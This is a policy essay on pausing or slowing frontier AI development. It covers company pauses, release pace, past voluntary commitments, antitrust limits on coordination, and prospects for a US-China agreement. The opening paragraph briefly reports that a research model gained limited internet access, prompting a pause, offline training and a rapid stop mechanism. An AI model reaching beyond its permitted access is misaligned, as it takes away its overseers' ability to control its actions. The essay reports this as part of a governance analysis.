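OpenAI has stopped work on its best models, a step that Anthropic's essays only discuss. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second, broader pause, in which the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

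In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

These decisions count against the claim that competition prevents a company from stopping. OpenAI stopped at short notice while its rivals carried on, and no law required it to stop. But the two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and the first covered only part of the company's training. Both were reactions to safety problems rather than planned slowdowns. A company that shelves a release can also keep using the model in its own research, which is the use that matters for recursive self-improvement.

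Companies kept releasing new models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October and said it led the field on some agent tasks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, soon after the cancelled October launch. Google DeepMind said in October that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the company's usual trend, and credited more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

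### Has the pace slowed?

The releases are inconclusive. Developers may have trained much of an October model before anyone made a pledge, and a company could release models just as often while improving each one less.

Altman's standard, "slower than it otherwise could be", is even harder to apply, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. Suppose help from AI would let a company improve its models at 2.5 times the old rate, and safety work costs it a fifth of that speed. It then improves them at

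2.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 2 times the old rate.

The company could truthfully say it was pacing itself while outsiders saw progress twice as fast as before. To return to the old rate, it would have to give up 60% of its possible speed.

A fixed baseline would be easier to check. Amodei hopes that slowing down could buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If they would take T years at the present pace, and developers slow to a fraction r of that pace, the time gained is

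T × (1/r − 1).

If T is one year, gaining another year means halving the pace, and gaining two means cutting it to a third. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, so halving the pace would only return the company to roughly its speed in that period. That would still be a large concession, even though few people considered the 2025 pace slow at the time.

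| Evidence | What would show a slowdown | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores over time | A flatter trend after September 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic, which mostly covers earlier months |
| Dates of training runs | Runs that start or finish later than planned | OpenAI's account of its pauses |
| Compute and staff | A larger share for safety work | Data that METR has seen in part at Anthropic |

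None of this shows whether the frontier has slowed since September, because less than three months is too short to see a change in a noisy trend. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and a modest slowdown could easily go undetected within that range. The most useful test available would be for METR to repeat its assessment with the same method in spring 2027, provided Anthropic let it publish the result.

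### How well did companies keep earlier promises?

The closest precedent is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The signers promised to set their own risk thresholds and to publish a framework explaining them before the next summit in February 2025. Four companies later joined the original sixteen. In its count for 2025, METR found twelve published frameworks, so about two fifths of the twenty signers had not published one, although this was the easiest promise to check.

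The frameworks were thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would accept or said at what level of capability it would pause development. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company might be more careful in practice, but it can't have been constrained much by a pause threshold it never wrote down.

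Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which graded 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average score was only a little over 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft. The researchers used only what companies had disclosed, so a company with good but undisclosed security would also have scored zero. They mainly recommended that companies publish evidence of how they meet each commitment.

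Loose wording makes breaches of a commitment hard to prove. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety document for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which call for transparency about risks. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline, so both positions were defensible.

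Companies can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, dropping a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while Anthropic's competitors raced ahead. Seven months later Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent, but the earlier change is relevant to how far anyone can rely on the new pledge.

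Voluntary promises can make later laws easier to pass, which is the best argument for them. Once several large companies have adopted a practice, they can't easily tell legislators that the practice is impossible. At least one voluntary promise has already become law. Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 made this compulsory for the largest developers from January 2026. The same could happen with evaluators inside companies, since Amodei now wants a law to require them.

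### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The second step of Amodei's plan could violate antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to improve their models by no more than a set amount each year, a court might well treat this as a limit on output. Companies that break the law face heavy fines, their executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

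Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

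Regulators have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be holding back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement. That difference matters morally, but they couldn't be sure that a judge would accept it.

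| What companies do | How US law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Legal |
| Several ask Congress together for a speed limit | Legal, because the law protects lobbying |
| Several write common safety tests | Usually legal if the tests don't unfairly exclude rivals |
| Several agree on how fast to improve their models | Probably illegal without an exemption |
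| All obey a speed limit that Congress has set | Legal |

Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination need government support. Both are right, because they are talking about different rows of the table. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission for its September pause, but agreeing on the dates with Anthropic and Google would have carried antitrust risk.

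A company that publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do may be inviting them to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war. Calling for a law that covers everyone carries much less risk, which may be one reason company heads ask for one.

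Congress could exempt a slowdown agreement from antitrust law, as it has done for other kinds of agreements. In 2020 the government used an exemption in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan. Neither step would protect companies from the European Commission, which applies EU law to agreements that affect European customers.

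Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to any such waiver. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, he wrote, a small group of commercially aligned companies can't write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He pointed out that the companies all come from one country. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further and said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Both men have business interests in the matter, but Gomez's worry is well founded. A limit on the pace of frontier development would protect whichever company is leading when it starts, and a shared safety standard can be expensive enough to shut out smaller companies.

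Legislators could answer most of this objection by writing the limit themselves, after public hearings at which Cohere could speak. If they preferred an exemption, they could require the companies to publish the agreement, have a regulator approve it, and set it to expire after a year or two. Amodei's November essay is a step toward this because it proposes principles for a law, although a company still wrote the first draft.

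### Competitors and shareholders

In June, three months before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic argued against slowing down alone. According to Quartz, the company said that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another, and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't believe that Anthropic wanted a slowdown. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that Amodei seemed to want "to keep going full speed ahead".

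The stock market adds to this pressure. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share offering on record and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter and has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. These commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic has to grow very fast to pay for them. As a public benefit corporation, it may legally weigh its mission against profit, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue over a slowdown, but they can still sell their shares. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work, which delays the same pressure.

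A company that is ahead does have some room to slow down alone. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by four months and cuts its pace to 80% of the rival's. It loses a fifth of a month of lead every month, and the rival catches up after

4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months.

By then the leader has delayed the frontier by four months, the length of its original lead. It can't delay the frontier any further by itself, because the rival now sets the pace. If the three or four leading American companies all slowed down, even without an agreement, they could delay the frontier by at most their joint lead over the next group, mostly Chinese developers that have made no such promise.

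## Is there a political path to a binding agreement?

Any slowdown that outlasts the American companies' joint lead needs the Chinese government's cooperation. Amodei's September plan ends with an attempt to get it. He described four levels of agreement that governments might reach, which Huamani and Chan list from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few dangerous uses, testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause.

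### From a narrow ban to a pause

The narrow ban would cover "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. Governments would give up very little, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to make such weapons and none of them wants terrorists to have any. Developers of open-weight models would lose more, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. A strict ban might therefore stop developers from releasing the most capable ones. At present this would affect China most, because its companies make the best open-weight models.

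Examiners could test a company's safeguards by trying to get forbidden help from its models, but they couldn't check whether a military laboratory was using a private copy. Governments sometimes accept commitments they can't fully verify when they have little reason to cheat. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither had any way to verify the other's compliance.

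Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would cover risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It would delay each launch somewhat. Governments would also lose some secrecy, because testing how well a model breaks into networks would show rivals what the government's own spies could do with it. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale and that the tests were thorough, and models used only internally would go untested. China has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, partly to control political content, so it would probably object less to testing than to foreign testers.

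A speed limit on AI development would take away part of an advantage that might otherwise compound. Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would do little strategic harm, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison only partly supports his view, because the United States and the Soviet Union found another way to compete. In 1972 they froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but they didn't limit warheads, and both then put more warheads on each missile. Under a limit on AI's role in research, companies might similarly compete through larger training runs, and satellites couldn't be used to check what their models were working on.

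In his November essay, Amodei called for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models are still to come once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

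Inspectors would need to know when the wait started, as well as what each model was used for. Anthropic's wait begins only "after training", so a company that followed the same wording could put an unfinished model to work and declare its training complete later. A treaty would have to start the wait at a point the company couldn't choose.

A general slowdown or pause would require governments to give up economic growth and any hope of a decisive military lead. They would also have to check almost everything that Scher and colleagues' draft covers, including hidden chips and research. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown is possible "in theory", but the necessary coordination is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments could instead limit data centres' access to electricity and water, which each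 could do at home.

The agreements that are easiest to reach would delay superintelligence the least, but they might build habits of inspection that the harder ones need. Some of the preparation is also the same for every agreement. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, though they did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Governments could fund this work now, before deciding how much restraint they will accept.

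### The United States

On 22 September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also promised to have the Justice Department watch the technology. He offered to enforce existing American law, with no role for other countries.

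The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. Aguirre recounts that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed out the clash between the company heads and their president. Their requests were modest, though, roughly matching the testing level of Amodei's scale, and a briefing does not commit the Council to anything.

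Trump sounded more flexible in November. "I don't mind guardrails", he said early in the month, provided they don't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A narrow ban and voluntary testing could fit within these remarks, but a legal limit on the pace of AI development could not. Supporters of a deal could still appeal to his condition about China, because a limit that both countries followed would not leave the United States behind.

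But his administration favors less regulation at home. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House has also proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress enacted the framework, it might override California's SB 53, and an existing agency would have to carry out any inspections the United States agreed to.

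Senators from both parties began promoting different forms of oversight in September, according to an executive quoted by Huamani and Chan. The Sanders and Casar bill is the most drastic proposal. In early December, legislators were considering adding stricter chip export controls to the annual defence bill, but these are meant to keep China behind and don't restrain American companies (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026). Democrats won the November midterm elections, so the Congress that meets in January may be more willing to regulate. Any bill it passes will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

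### China

China has been keener on international AI institutions than the United States, at least in its official statements. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls China the first major power to formally propose such a body, and argues that AI needs its own institution just as nuclear technology needed the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the nuclear agency has inspectors, whereas Li presented his organization mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries, and did not propose that it limit anyone's models.

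China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In February 2025 it also signed the statement of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. But in 2026 it signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. It may have been reluctant to endorse them because European governments had drafted both texts and American companies had signed the Paris Call.

Xi visited Washington in late September, days after Trump's UN speech. The seventh of the results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a communication channel for AI incidents and a China-US AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with its next exchange due in November. An earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement, so a standing dialogue is progress. But ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened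 at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the leaders left their technology competition unresolved. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump was rejecting such calls within a week of the summit.

Xi kept to general terms on a slowdown. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he said AI must develop under human control, and contrasts this with Trump's repeated dismissal of the dangers. A government can believe in human control and still want to build the most capable models as fast as possible. The agreed list doesn't mention the pace of development.

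China also has reasons to distrust the proposal. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would first agree among themselves and then approach authoritarian governments. Amodei also wrote in November that the United States should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials could easily read this as a request to slow down while their main rival keeps restricting their access to chips. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related criticism. It accepts Amodei's view of the danger but argues that a body with legitimacy beyond one coalition should have authority over the most dangerous systems, and that the people exposed to the risks should help write the rules.

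### Britain, France and the UN

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

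The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China are both members. In 2019 its leaders, including Trump and Xi, endorsed a set of AI principles, but these were voluntary and general, and the group normally works by consensus. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the other leaders adopted a declaration over its objections. Britain could seek a compact without the United States in 2027, but it would have the same gap as the Call for Control.

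Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Waiting avoids burdening British companies alone, but it leaves British negotiators without a working law to offer as a model. Nothing announced so far includes a speed limit or a capability threshold.

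France has partly different aims. According to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build frontier open-source models. This could make other countries less dependent on American and Chinese companies. It would also add another frontier developer, with models that anyone could download, so it fits badly with a slowdown.

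The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his last address to the General Assembly's leaders. He also wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and argued that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared existential danger. Guterres is stepping down after a decade, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical. A secretary-general can draw attention to AI risks and bring governments together, but can't make the United States or China accept a limit.

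### How does the race change the incentives?

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so a training run that used all of Colossus 2 for a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. This figure doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, and it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese companies' best models are only some months behind.

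To see what a lead does to the prospects of a deal, suppose each government must either hold back or race. Let a be how much better off it is when both hold back than when it races and its rival holds back. Let b be how much worse off it is when it holds back and its rival races than when both race. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worthwhile when

q × a > (1 − q) × b, or q > b / (a + b).

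If b is twice a, a government has to be at least 67% confident that its rival will hold back. A large lead reduces b for the country in front, because it would still be ahead for a while if the other cheated. Halving b lowers the required confidence to 50%. The lead also reduces a for the country behind, because racing while the leader holds back is its best chance to catch up. Halving a instead raises the required confidence to 80%. If a government would rather overtake a restrained rival than have both hold back, a is negative and no level of confidence is enough.

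These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people can argue both ways about whether the American lead makes an agreement easier. The lead could help because the United States can slow down without falling behind, and its inspectors would have more time to catch a rival with far fewer chips. China might welcome a limit too, because without one American companies could use their computing power to automate research and pull further ahead.

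The leading country in AI may see no reason to negotiate if it expects to win, and its rival may reject an agreement that would keep it permanently behind. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to put them under international control once an inspection system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the American weapons destroyed first, and built its own bomb by 1949. The two countries agreed to limit their missiles only in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. These two cases can't establish that parity makes agreement possible, especially since relations between the countries had also improved for other reasons.

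The kind of limit they discuss also matters. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries halve their pace. The gap in ability stays the same, but China now needs a year to reach what the United States has today. Under a fixed ceiling, the United States stops at the ceiling and China catches up. The United States would therefore tend to prefer a speed limit, and China a ceiling. Scher and colleagues' ban avoids part of this disagreement by setting a ceiling that both countries' leading companies have already passed, but both countries would have to give up far more. A speed limit combined with looser chip controls might suit China better, though Amodei opposes that trade and Congress is moving toward tighter controls.

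### Which legal form could it take?

International lawyers have begun to respond to the companies' warnings. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argue that the warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Others are less sure that law is the right tool. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) separates the question of whether international governance is desirable from the question of whether to use international law. Governments that want rules have at least four routes.

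| Route | Speed | Binding force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Months to decades | Binding on states that join | Needs two thirds of the US Senate |
| Framework convention with later protocols | Often a quick start, then slow | Binding, but the first text may contain no limits | States can refuse the protocols |
| US-China executive agreement | Weeks to months once both agree | Can be binding | A later president can leave |
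| Matching national laws | Depends on each legislature | Binding on companies, not between states | No right to inspect the other country |

Countries can agree on a treaty quickly when the main parties are ready. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and it was in force by October. They had already been talking for years, and they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States and China signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it can't take effect until they and several other countries do. A limit on the pace of AI research would need inspections at least as intrusive as those that held up a ban on underground tests.

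A framework convention lets governments agree on aims first and limits later, as they did for the ozone layer. They tried the same with climate change and achieved much less. They adopted a convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets for rich countries in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005 and the United States never joined. For AI, a convention could set up an inspectorate and a way of defining thresholds, and leave the thresholds to protocols. This approach would suit a danger decades away better than one that Amodei expects within months.

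The US president can conclude an executive agreement without the Senate's two-thirds vote. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers took this form, and both houses of Congress approved it by ordinary majorities. Some form of approval might be needed again, because a 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a frontier model is an armament. The president could act fastest alone, but China would take into account that the next president could abandon the agreement just as fast.

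Countries can pass matching laws without a treaty. In 1988, bank regulators from the leading economies agreed on minimum capital rules without binding one another, then wrote them into their own national rules. The United States and China could do something similar with a 60-day wait, though neither would gain a right to inspect the other, and each could repeal its law at any time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's longer plan puts international coordination first. A country that regulates first learns what works and shows that it is serious, but its companies bear the costs alone until others follow.

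National law matters on every route, because an international agreement usually doesn't bind a private company until a government writes it into domestic law. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed the law to carry it out a year and a half later. The same delay for an AI agreement would leave several generations of models uncovered, so Congress would have to pass the domestic law at about the time the United States joined.

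The UN Security Council offers a faster route for narrow rules. In 2004 it ordered every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and the order was binding without ratification. The United States and China could support a similar resolution against AI that helps people make biological weapons, since neither would lose much. Both have a veto, so the Council could not force either to slow its AI development.

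For the harder levels, an executive agreement backed by matching laws looks like the most realistic route while Trump is president. The two governments have agreed on only one part of it, the incident channel. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a similar channel, their hotline, in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban treaty. But they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous autumn, and the break-in at Hugging Face has not frightened either of today's governments nearly as much.
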